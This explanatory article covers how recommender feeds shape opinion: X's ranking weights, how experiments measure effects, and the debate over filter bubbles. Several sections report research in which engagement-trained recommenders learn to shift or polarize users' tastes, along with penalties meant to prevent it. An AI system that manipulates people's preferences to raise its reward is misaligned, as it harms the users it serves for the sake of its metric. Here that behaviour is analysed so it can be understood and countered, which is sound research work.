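# Persuasion beyond language: how recommender systems, images and voices shape opinion

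## How a system can influence people without addressing them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), traces the first widely known one to Amazon in the late 1990s. Netflix followed in 2000, and the large social media companies adopted them in the 2010s. Most people now encounter recommender systems through feeds, the scrolling columns of posts or videos on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X (formerly Twitter). A chronological feed lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In an algorithmic feed, software chooses and orders the items by predicting how the user will react to them.

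A chatbot changes someone's mind with sentences it composed for that person, while a feed influences people by choosing among words and pictures that other people made. A user who comes away from an evening on X with a new opinion may well have got it from an argument somebody typed, but the feed's own contribution is non-verbal. It selects which posts the user sees and in what order. Influence of this kind is indirect because it works through what a person sees, or how that content looks and sounds, rather than through a message the system addresses to them. Images, voices and gestures are non-verbal channels too.

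The order of a feed can determine much of what people see, because they miss whatever is below the point where they stop scrolling. Instagram reported that by 2016, when its feed was still chronological, users missed 70% of the posts in it.

The line between words and selection has nothing to do with intent. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, treat chatbots and recommender systems as two kinds of AI persuasion, and they count a change of belief as persuasion whether or not anyone meant to cause it. One of their examples is a chatbot: in 2022 LaMDA, a Google language model, convinced the engineer Blake Lemoine that it was sentient, which nobody at Google wanted. Feeds can have unplanned effects in the same way. (Whether an unplanned effect can amount to manipulation is a separate dispute.)

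### Four things that can change

"Influence" covers at least four outcomes, and much of the argument about feeds arises because people treat evidence about one as evidence about another. Suppose a feed starts showing a user more posts about burglary.

- **Attention** changes first: she spends more of her evening on crime and less on football.
- Her **beliefs** may change, if she comes to think that burglaries are rising.
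- Her **preferences** may change, if she now wants longer prison sentences, or simply wants more crime stories.
- Her **behaviour** changes if she buys a lock, reposts a story or votes differently.

Any of these can happen without the others. She might read about burglary every night and still believe, correctly, that her street is safe. Many of the political experiments measure warmth or hostility towards a group, which falls somewhere between belief and preference. Psychologists call this an attitude. Burtell and Woodside, following older work on persuasion, describe it as an inclination to approach or avoid someone or something. They think attitudes matter more than stated opinions because attitudes are more closely tied to behaviour.

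Platforms automatically record attention and some behaviour as engagement: clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. They do not observe beliefs or preferences unless they ask users about them. This makes a preference shift, meaning a change in what a user wants, very hard to detect from the company's own logs. If cooking videos fill someone's feed after a month, the clicks look the same whether he has grown fond of cooking or the system has detected that he always was.

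Engagement is also a poor guide to what people care about. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users who filled in a survey based on a standard scale of 19 personal values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers scored the posts in each person's "Following" feed and algorithmic "For You" feed against those answers. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, apparently because people react to what annoys them. This is good evidence about attention and behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone's values changed, because the study compared which posts the ranking favoured, not how those posts affected readers.

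### How a feed is built

X is the best detailed example because it has published more of its ranking code than any other large platform. Other platforms' ranking systems have much the same design.

A recommender system first gathers a pool of candidate posts, because it can't score every post for every user. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put this pool at about 1,700 posts in the version of the code that X released in 2025. Some of the posts come from accounts the user follows. The software finds the rest, from accounts the user doesn't follow, by matching a numerical summary of the user's past activity against similar summaries of posts.

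**Predicting reactions.** For each candidate, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the user will react in each of several ways. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) lists fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering over the post, following its author, muting the author and reporting the post. Roughly speaking, the model extrapolates from how similar users treated similar posts, without a separate measure of what makes a post good.

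**Weighting and adding.** The system multiplies each probability by a weight and sums the results:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform has chosen for that reaction. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post the user would probably report ranks lower.

**Ordering and filtering.** The system sorts posts by adjusted score. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X published in August 2026, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts containing muted words before scoring, and spam or gore afterwards. The ranking selects 50 posts, of which 35 reach the screen.

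An invented example shows how the weights affect ranking. Suppose a like is worth 1 and a reply 10. For post A, a pleasant photograph of a town square, the model predicts a 10% chance that a particular user will like it and a 1% chance that they will reply. For post B, a complaint about the plan to close the square to cars, it predicts a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. Post A scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20. Post B scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 0.45, so the more disputed post ranks higher, even though the user is twice as likely to like post A.

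With these probabilities, B wins whenever a reply is worth more than about 1.7 likes. Real weights have been well past that. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a like 0.5 and a reply 13.5, and that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. Here are the two invented posts under each scheme, leaving out every other reaction:

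| Weights | Like | Reply | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Invented example | 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Twitter, 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.565 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.225 |

Such weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of reactions that have already happened. The weight of −234 for a report in the August code therefore doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as some people claimed. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is usually tiny, and the weight has to be large for the term to have a noticeable effect on the score.

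Calling post B "disputed" is also an assumption, because the formula counts insults, corrections and thank-yous alike as replies. Narayanan suspects that a heavy weight on comments rewards quarrels. Facebook's 2018 formula counted a reshare as 30 likes. The company cut that to 1.5 in 2020 after it saw what sort of post was spreading, but comments kept a high weight throughout. Narayanan also quotes a former social media producer on Fox News's practice of posting divisive material to draw comments. Li and Gao instead treat replies as the thoughtful reaction, since a reply takes some reading and writing and a repost takes one tap. They compared X posts from the 2024 US election that had drawn equal total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes on posts that linked to low-credibility sites, and 46.4% on posts that linked to high-credibility sites. A reply-heavy post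 may therefore contain a quarrel or a decent conversation, and the score alone can't distinguish them.

The prediction step produces a forecast that can be right or wrong, but the weights, as Li and Gao point out, are the platform's judgement about what each reaction is worth. In the example, the row about parking spread because someone at the company decided that a reply was worth ten likes, not because anyone chose to promote the row. Companies often revise these judgements, and sometimes they also change what they predict. In October 2026 Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

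### How researchers measure an effect

Published code reveals little about how a feed affects its users. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which X's running system depends on something the release leaves out, such as a model, a list of labels or a configuration value, and the parts that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect. Even complete code would not reveal the feed's effects. The code Twitter released in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), Narayanan warns against assuming that this gave those posts two to four times the audience. Reach depends on how users respond, and then on how the system responds to them, so the true figure could be lower or higher, and only an experiment could measure it.

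Experiments usually assign people to different feeds at random. This makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If the groups differ afterwards, the cause is either the feed or chance, and statisticians can work out how large a difference chance alone could plausibly produce.

Some participants will not stick to the feed they are assigned. Suppose 1,000 people receive a chronological feed and half of them switch back within days. A researcher who drops those who switched biases the comparison, because the people who remain are the sort who don't mind a chronological feed, while the other group has not been filtered in this way. The standard remedy is to compare everyone by assigned group, whatever they did afterwards, but this dilutes the measured effect. If the new feed moved those who stayed by 4 points on some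 scale and had no effect on those who switched, the reported effect would be 2 points.

Researchers commonly measure political feelings with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100 degrees. Someone who gives her own party 75 and the opposing party 25 has a gap of 50, and researchers call this gap affective polarization. Results on different scales are hard to compare, so researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in the sample. If ratings of the other party have an SD of 25 degrees, a shift of 2.5 degrees is 0.1 SD. For yes-or-no outcomes, they use percentage points. A rise in turnout from 40% to 42% is two percentage points but also a 5% increase, and headline writers tend to use the larger number.

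A shift of 0.1 SD, or two and a half degrees, is close to nothing for one person. Many people's answers would vary more than that from one week to the next for no reason. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one from the group whose ratings rose will give the higher rating about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the feed had no effect. A researcher needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

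Across a large population, the same shift can decide a close vote. If support for a measure follows a bell curve among ten million users, and half support it just enough to vote yes, moving everyone by 0.1 SD raises the yes share from 50% to 54%, a gain of 400,000 people. This calculation rests on generous assumptions: that the shift lasts, that survey answers carry over into votes, and that nothing else counteracts it. The average also doesn't show who moved. A mean effect of 0.1 SD could come from everyone shifting slightly, or from one person in twenty shifting by two SDs while the rest stay put, and these raise very different concerns.

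The same contrast between the person and the crowd appears in ranking models, whose predictions are poor for any one user but accurate in the aggregate. Narayanan notes that on most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. He thinks the power of these systems lies in this aggregate accuracy.

He also identifies an effect that comparisons of individuals cannot detect. Experiments on users assume that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. But if politicians learn that rude posts reach more people and become ruder, users with chronological feeds see the rude posts too, just as users with algorithmic feeds do. Both groups change together, and the measured difference between them could be zero.

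How much feeds appear to shape opinion therefore depends partly on where one looks, and researchers hold three different views. The first is that a system trained for engagement, especially long-term engagement, will learn to change its users, because some kinds of user are easier to predict and keep. The second is that people mostly see what they would have chosen anyway, so a feed follows their tastes far more than it shapes them. The third is that feeds change what a whole public sees and considers normal, even where trials show hardly any change in individual users.

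## The view that a system trained for engagement will learn to change its users

A recommender system can raise engagement by getting better at finding what a user already likes, or by turning the user into someone easier to please. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that the winning strategy for software built to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted in a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*). Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click.

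The argument requires three things, and none of them depends on the software understanding politics or planning to change anyone. First, some tastes must produce more engagement than others. This is plausible, and *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a platform may hold more material for some tastes, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Second, recommendations must be able to move people towards the tastes that produce more engagement. Third, the training must count later engagement, because the shift may reduce engagement at first. Reinforcement learning does this. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total over a whole sequence. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing the next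 recommendation a policy.

In a hypothetical example, serving a user's present tastes earns 0.4 units of engagement a day. Showing her other material earns only 0.3 on the first day, but it shifts her to tastes that earn 0.6 a day from then on. Over ten days, serving her present tastes earns 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 units, and shifting them earns 0.3 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.7. A system that maximizes engagement over all ten days therefore shifts her tastes, while one that maximizes only the first day's engagement keeps serving her present tastes because 0.4 is more than 0.3.

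The horizon needn't be long in this example, since the shift is already ahead after two days, by 0.9 to 0.8. Nor does the shift have to be reliable. If the other material changed only one user in ten, and the system went back to serving the present tastes of the rest, the average over ten days would still be 4.08. Designers usually make later rewards count for less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each day of delay. Over an endless run, shifting the user pays whenever

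$$0.3 + \frac{0.6\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{0.4}{1-\gamma}$$

which simplifies to γ > 1/3. A short-horizon system is one with γ set to zero.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the underlying idea with a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if it can affect its own reward by way of that variable. In the diagram, this means that a path of arrows runs from the system's action, through the variable, to the reward. For a long-horizon recommender, one such path runs from today's recommendation to the user's later tastes to later clicks. The diagram shows that the path exists, but not how much a system could gain by using it, which depends on the users.

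### A recommender that learned to polarize

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a simulation to test whether standard training would teach a recommender to change its users' tastes. They call this behaviour user tampering, and say a system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' later tastes.

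Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender offers each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. The recommender has data on which of its past suggestions drew clicks, but not on these probabilities. They then added a rule that each article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. They based this rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

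The trained policy mostly showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the run, which revealed where they stood. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, although they clicked on few of these. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, and by then they had moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom the recommender could not polarize in this simulation, got roughly what they had liked from the start. The policy went through the same three phases with users it had not been trained on.

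The gain was small, though. A strong-left user who never changes clicks on about 12 of 30 left-wing articles. One who reaches the 75% ceiling by the halfway point clicks on about 11 in the second half, plus any from the first half. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their policy with a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the run and then sticks to the source with the best record, and the two earned similar rewards. They find this alarming because training kept converging on the polarizing policy when a milder one would have done about as well. The result also suggests that a company in this position could forbid the polarizing policy and lose very little.

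The authors acknowledge that their simulation is highly abstract, and that it shows tampering is possible but not much about how it would look on a real platform. They wrote the polarizing rule into the simulated users, so the experiment is evidence that training will find such a rule, but not that real people follow it.

### Forecasting and penalizing a shift

Carroll and colleagues, whose co-authors include Russell, start from a practical question: how could a company find out what a new policy would do to people's tastes before releasing it? They represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, the vector $u_t$, and each item as another list, $x_t$. The engagement value of an item is the product of the two:

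$$\hat r_t = u_t^{\top} x_t$$

Suppose a user's tastes are 0.8 for gardening and 0.2 for crime. A video purely about crime is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to him, and one purely about gardening is worth 0.8.

Since no company can observe $u_t$, Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on records of what each user saw and chose. Given a user's history, the network outputs a probability distribution over that user's current preferences. A fixed formula, the choice model, converts this distribution into the probability that the user will choose each item in the next list. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices users made. To estimate how a new policy would change preferences, the software draws a list of items from that policy, draws a simulated choice from the network, adds both to the history, and repeats. It runs this simulation many times.

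The weak point is the choice model, which the designer has to supply. Carroll and colleagues think some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable, because preferences never appear in the data. In their tests, a moderately wrong choice model did little damage. It also predicted choices less well, which would give a company some warning that the model was wrong.

**Safe shifts.** A forecast doesn't reveal whether a change is bad, and the authors avoid ruling on which tastes people should have. Instead they list some changes that they trust and flag any policy that departs far from them. The crudest version trusts only the user's initial preferences, so that any change counts as suspect. A second version trusts the changes that would happen under a recommender that picks items at random, which they use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender at all. They measure the gap between what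 a policy does to a user and the trusted alternative as

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top} u_t - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

*D* is the sum of the differences between two values for each item the user chose under the policy: its value by his current tastes and its value by the tastes he would have had under the safe shift. If months of crime videos have moved the gardener's tastes to 0.3 for gardening and 0.9 for crime, a crime video is worth 0.9 to him now and only 0.2 to his earlier self, so it adds 0.7 to *D*.

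**The penalty.** To train a policy that avoids such gaps, Carroll and colleagues add two terms to the usual goal of maximizing engagement:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right]$$

Here $u_0$ is the user's initial preferences, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is their preferences under the random recommender, and the two weights ν set how much each matters. The policy now gets the most reward for items that the user enjoys and would also have enjoyed if their preferences had not been shifted.

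Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users because estimates can be checked against true preferences only in a simulation. Tastes in the simulation are directions on a circle, and everyone starts near 130°. They made users choose less randomly when their tastes are around 80° and especially around 270°, so a recommender gets more engagement from people whose tastes lie there. Users' tastes change by a rule adapted from an economic theory, in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy while giving some weight to those they already have.

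The long-horizon policy moved users far from their starting point and bunched them in one region of the circle. The short-horizon policy did the same, but much more weakly. The scores below are totals per simulated user, averaged over 1,000 users.

| Policy | Value by tastes at the time | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
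| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement by 31% over the short-horizon policy. But the items that users ended up choosing would have had zero or slightly negative value by their initial preferences. On the summed measure, the long-horizon policy scored 35% below the short-horizon policy, which scored 40% below the penalized long-horizon policy.

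The penalized policy was trained on the sum in the last column, so its first place there is unsurprising. The comparison between the two unpenalized policies is more informative, because neither was trained on that sum. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalty's effect on engagement as slight, but 5.28 is 30% below 7.49, a loss that a company dependent on advertising would notice. The penalized policy also arguably overcorrected, since its items suited users' initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). Carroll and colleagues themselves say that a system that works to keep people's tastes fixed is undesirable.

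A real company would have to use the learned model in place of true preferences, and the scores calculated that way were too high. One unpenalized policy scored 7.17 using the model and 3.36 using true preferences. Penalized policies still scored well above unpenalized ones when the model was used.

A more serious limit, which the authors acknowledge, is that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and not every real setting may be like that. They add that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

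### Why a short horizon is not enough

A system can change its users' tastes even if it is trained only for immediate engagement, which is the obvious remedy. The short-horizon policy in the table did so, although its training did not reward it. If exposure strengthens a taste, showing people content that matches their strongest interest makes that interest stronger still. The system would then predict the stronger interest and show more of the same content, narrowing the feed without being rewarded for it.

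Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this family of effects in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives, caused by the system's own behaviour. On a news site, readers' interests may change, or the mix of readers may change because some leave and others stay. Such shifts aren't always bad. For example, when a collision alarm works well, the driver brakes and the predicted collision doesn't happen.

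A short-horizon recommender would do better in the future if its readers became more predictable, but its training ignores future reward, so it doesn't act on this incentive. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they showed that a routine change to the training method, called population-based training, can expose it. Engineers train many copies of a program side by side and periodically replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learns only from its immediate reward, but the selection step favours copies that happen to have made their later tasks easier.

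They first demonstrated this with a small game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by a full point. A program that maximizes only the current round's reward should defect every time, and programs under ordinary training did. With population-based training and large populations, programs often learned to cooperate, although nobody had changed the reward. Q-learning, a standard method, failed to defect consistently in three runs out of five, even without the selection step of population-based training and with γ, the weight on future rewards, set to zero. The program's last move and its present one were usually the same, so its reward estimates attributed the benefits of the earlier move to the present one.

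Next they simulated a news recommender. Showing a reader an article on some topic always increased that reader's interest in the topic, and readers became more likely to return when the top article matched their interests. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and quicker to learn. It also changed the readership faster, and changed readers' interests both faster and further. Most of this could be a side effect of better predictions, so it helps to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Those with population-based training had shifted their readers more at accuracies above about 60%, but less at lower accuracies.

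Krueger and colleagues say they built the drift into this simulation and tested only whether the training method could increase it. But the mechanism doesn't depend on their software. A company that tries several versions of a feed and keeps the one whose users come back most is doing much the same kind of selection, even if each version is optimized only for the next click.

### Taking the incentive away

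Krueger and colleagues tried moving each recommender to a different set of readers at every step, so that it could never benefit from having changed anyone. This worked in the small game but failed in the news simulation. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more thorough remedy, which is to remove any reward that comes from changing the user's tastes. The system still counts later engagement, but calculates it as if those tastes had developed in some default way, whatever it recommended. A recommendation can still earn credit for being enjoyable or for keeping a user loyal.

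The calculation holds tastes where they were, so in the invented example with 4.0 and 5.7 it never uses the higher figure of 0.6 a day. The best total that begins with the other material is 0.3 + 9 × 0.4 = 3.9, so leaving the user alone wins. The penalty of Carroll and colleagues keeps the 5.7 but adds terms that favour leaving her alone. Ten days of the other material would have been worth 3.0 to her original self. With one penalty term of weight ν, shifting her scores 5.7 + 3.0ν and leaving her alone scores 4.0 + 4.0ν, so leaving her alone wins only if ν is above 1.7. With the two equally weighted terms that Carroll and colleagues used, and supposing that a random feed would leave her tastes alone, shifting her scores 11.7 and leaving her alone scores 12.0, so the penalty only just prevents the shift.

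A system trained with a path-specific objective can still respond when its users change for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. Ordinary training teaches the robot to push the person in and take the short way. With a path-specific objective, the robot's reward is calculated as if the person stayed on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way. Similarly, if someone takes up politics through friends, a feed trained this way should recommend posts that match the new interest, but it should have had no incentive to create that interest.

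Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that this is practical. They note that a closely related method, which scores recommendations against a frozen model of the user's tastes, needs a detailed model of those tastes and an account of how they would have developed without the feed. They regard both as unsolved problems.

Farquhar and colleagues ran their method on the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues, with three different choices of default. All three slowed the drift in readers' interests but didn't stop it. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because readers in this simulation always grow more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender speeds this up by showing the same topics again and again. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only where influence that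 isn't aimed at any goal rarely does harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to such influence, since people already face pressure from many directions, but add that the material a person finds most interesting might happen to be the material that radicalizes them.

### How far ahead deployed systems look

X's published formula has no term for what a viewer will do next week, so on its own it is a short-horizon system. The planned models of viewing time don't change this, because viewing time is also an immediate reaction. But the formula doesn't show how the company chooses its weights. If staff compare sets of weights by how many people return over a month, they are selecting for effects over that month, even though the score for each post covers only immediate reactions.

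Other companies have used reinforcement learning directly. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that YouTube, Meta and others had led notable work on it, with significant gains in real-world performance. Kasirzadeh and Evans point to Horizon, a reinforcement-learning platform that Facebook described in 2018. So companies were using long-horizon methods outside the laboratory by 2022. These sources don't show how much YouTube's or Facebook's ranking relies on such methods in 2026, or whether the methods optimize over a single evening or a year.

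The length of the planning horizon matters because tastes may change slowly. Suppose that in the invented example the other material had to run for 60 days at 0.3 before the user's tastes changed. Shifting her tastes would then benefit the system only over a horizon of more than 90 days. A system that plans a single session ahead would have no incentive to shift tastes that take weeks to change, though it could still do so as a side effect. Experiments on live feeds, such as the one that switched X's algorithmic feed on or off, measure the effect of a feed as a whole and can't separate the effects of such an incentive from side effects.

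### Displayed ratings and real viewers

All the evidence so far concerns simulated people, whose tastes change because they are programmed to. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, tested real people in three laboratory experiments. In two of them, participants rated a television programme straight after watching it. They also saw the rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted they would give.

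The displayed number pulled viewers' own ratings towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it can work even with meaningless numbers. In a classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a spin of a wheel of fortune affected people's estimates of how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. The pull of the television ratings, by contrast, depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was. It also grew linearly with how far the researchers moved the displayed rating.

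*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, the team's 2011 workshop paper, explains why they had people rate something they had just watched for the first time. In an earlier experiment, people re-rated films they had seen long before. Their ratings were consistent when they saw no prediction, but shifted up or down when the display showed their old rating raised or lowered by a point. That shift could have been a memory error. Someone who has just finished a programme has no old opinion to recall, so the number must be affecting the judgement as it forms, or at least how the person reports it.

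The workshop paper also describes a feedback loop. The viewer's rating goes back into the system as data, and the company checks the system's accuracy by comparing predictions with ratings. If the prediction has influenced the rating, the system looks more accurate than it is. A follow-up, *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014), found that correcting the ratings afterwards works badly, probably because the prediction's effect varies so much between people and items. Some display designs did reduce the effect.

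These experiments support one step of Russell's argument, that what a recommender displays can change the preferences people express, but they show this only over minutes. A viewer who gives a comedy an extra half star because the screen showed a predicted rating of four may not want to watch more comedies the next week. The researchers, rather than a learning system, also chose to alter the predicted ratings.

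### Users who push back

Real users can also notice what a feed is doing and stop cooperating, and the incentive to shift them depends heavily on whether they do. If everyone in the invented example whom the other material fails to shift gets bored and leaves for good after the first day, the expected total over ten days becomes 0.3 + 5.4*q*, where *q* is the share of users who shift. This exceeds 4.0 only if *q* is above about 69%, compared with about 6% when the unshifted users stayed. Much of the disagreement about the incentive could depend on which of these thresholds is closer to real life.

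Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a user who monitors how far her opinion drifts. Opinions are numbers from −1 to 1. When she clicks on a recommendation, her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her friends' opinions and the recommendation. When she doesn't click, the average leaves out the recommendation. Whenever her opinion is further from her original one than some tolerance, she lowers her probability of clicking. They prove that if the recommendations and her friends' opinions stay far enough from her original opinion, this probability falls to zero, and the feed no longer influences her directly.

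A recommender can still influence a user who never clicks, through her friends. Suppose the weights are 0.4 on a person's original opinion, 0.2 on other people's opinions and 0.4 on the recommendation. Everyone starts at 0, and the feed always recommends 1. A friend who always clicks and listens only to himself settles at 0.5. A user who never clicks but listens to that friend settles at about 0.17, a third as far from where they both started.

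The model assumes, generously, that users remember their original opinion and can tell how far they have moved from it. Its mathematical results also assume that the platform's recommendation is fixed. A system that learned from clicks could do better by keeping its recommendations mild enough never to push the user past their tolerance. With the same weights and a tolerance of 0.3, a lone user would keep clicking on recommendations at 0.5 indefinitely and would settle at an opinion of 0.25.

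Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, model a platform that tries to move its users' opinions toward a target. Users discount a recommendation more heavily the further it is from what they already think, as people with confirmation bias do. If the platform sends everyone the same message, a more extreme message can therefore move opinion less. At one setting of the model, a constant recommendation of 0.4 eventually brings a neutral population to 0.4, while one of 0.9 leaves it at about 0.05 because users give the message so little weight. But when the platform tailors each recommendation to the user's current opinion and adjusts it as that opinion changes, it reaches its target from any starting point. A modified version of this strategy works even when the platform is unsure how strongly people discount distant views.

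That result favours Russell's view, since recommender systems are designed to tailor what they show to each person. But the platform in this model starts with a target opinion and an exact measure of each person's current opinion. A feed trained on engagement has neither, so it would have to learn from clicks alone which tastes are profitable and how to shift users toward them. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did this in a simulation with five users, three news sources and a polarizing effect that the designers had built in.

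## The view that people mostly see what they would have chosen anyway

Many researchers who study real users, rather than simulated ones, think that feeds mostly reflect people's existing tastes rather than shape them.

Researchers have tested a claim that the activist Eli Pariser made in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He argued that search engines and feeds would quietly cut people off from other views by showing them more of what they had already clicked on. In one of his examples, two people searched Google for "BP", and one got investment news about the oil company while the other got news of its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

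One-sided news diets also have an older explanation, which political scientists call selective exposure: people tend to choose political information that agrees with what they already believe. A man who buys the same conservative newspaper every morning can avoid liberal opinion without any software. Under either explanation, his browsing history will be full of conservative news, so a researcher also has to know what the system offered him to tell which is right.

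### Search results and the links people follow

In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) recorded which results Google showed people, which of those they followed, and which sites they visited on the web as a whole. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved each results page. The researchers collected these pages from 276 people around the 2018 US elections and 459 around those of 2020. They scored each news site from −1 (shared only by Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The table gives the gap in these scores between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

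| News sources | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| In the results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| In the results people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| In everything people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap grew as people had more choice. If Google had been sealing people into bubbles, the results it showed would have differed about as much as the sites they visited. For scale, 0.134 is the distance between Fox News and the further-right Breitbart, while 0.037 is only slightly more than the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Even the small gap in the results shown came largely from differences in what people searched for and in characteristics such as age. The version published in *Nature* in 2023 had slightly smaller samples, of 275 and 418 people according to Northeastern University, and reached the same conclusion.

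Search may even bring a more politically varied audience to news sites. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how widely each news site's visitors were spread along it. The average variance was 3.59 for visits through Google Search and 2.92 for visits that didn't involve Google.

This is strong evidence against Pariser's account of Google, at least for desktop computers in those years. It applies less well to feeds, because search results depend heavily on the query the user types, whereas the items in a feed are chosen without one.

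### Who watches extreme videos on YouTube

YouTube is a harder case for this view, because the company attributes 70% of viewing time to its recommendations. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She worried about the rabbit hole, a chain of recommendations in which each video is a little more extreme than the last.

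Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, studied the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. If recommendations pulled people towards the extremes, videos should become more extreme over a viewing session, but the researchers found no such trend. Far-right channels took up 0.30% of viewing time in 2019, up from 0.17% in 2016. That small share still meant about 335,000 Americans in an average month. The people who watched these channels also visited far-right sites elsewhere on the web. However, the records didn't include the videos YouTube had offered people, only the ones they watched.

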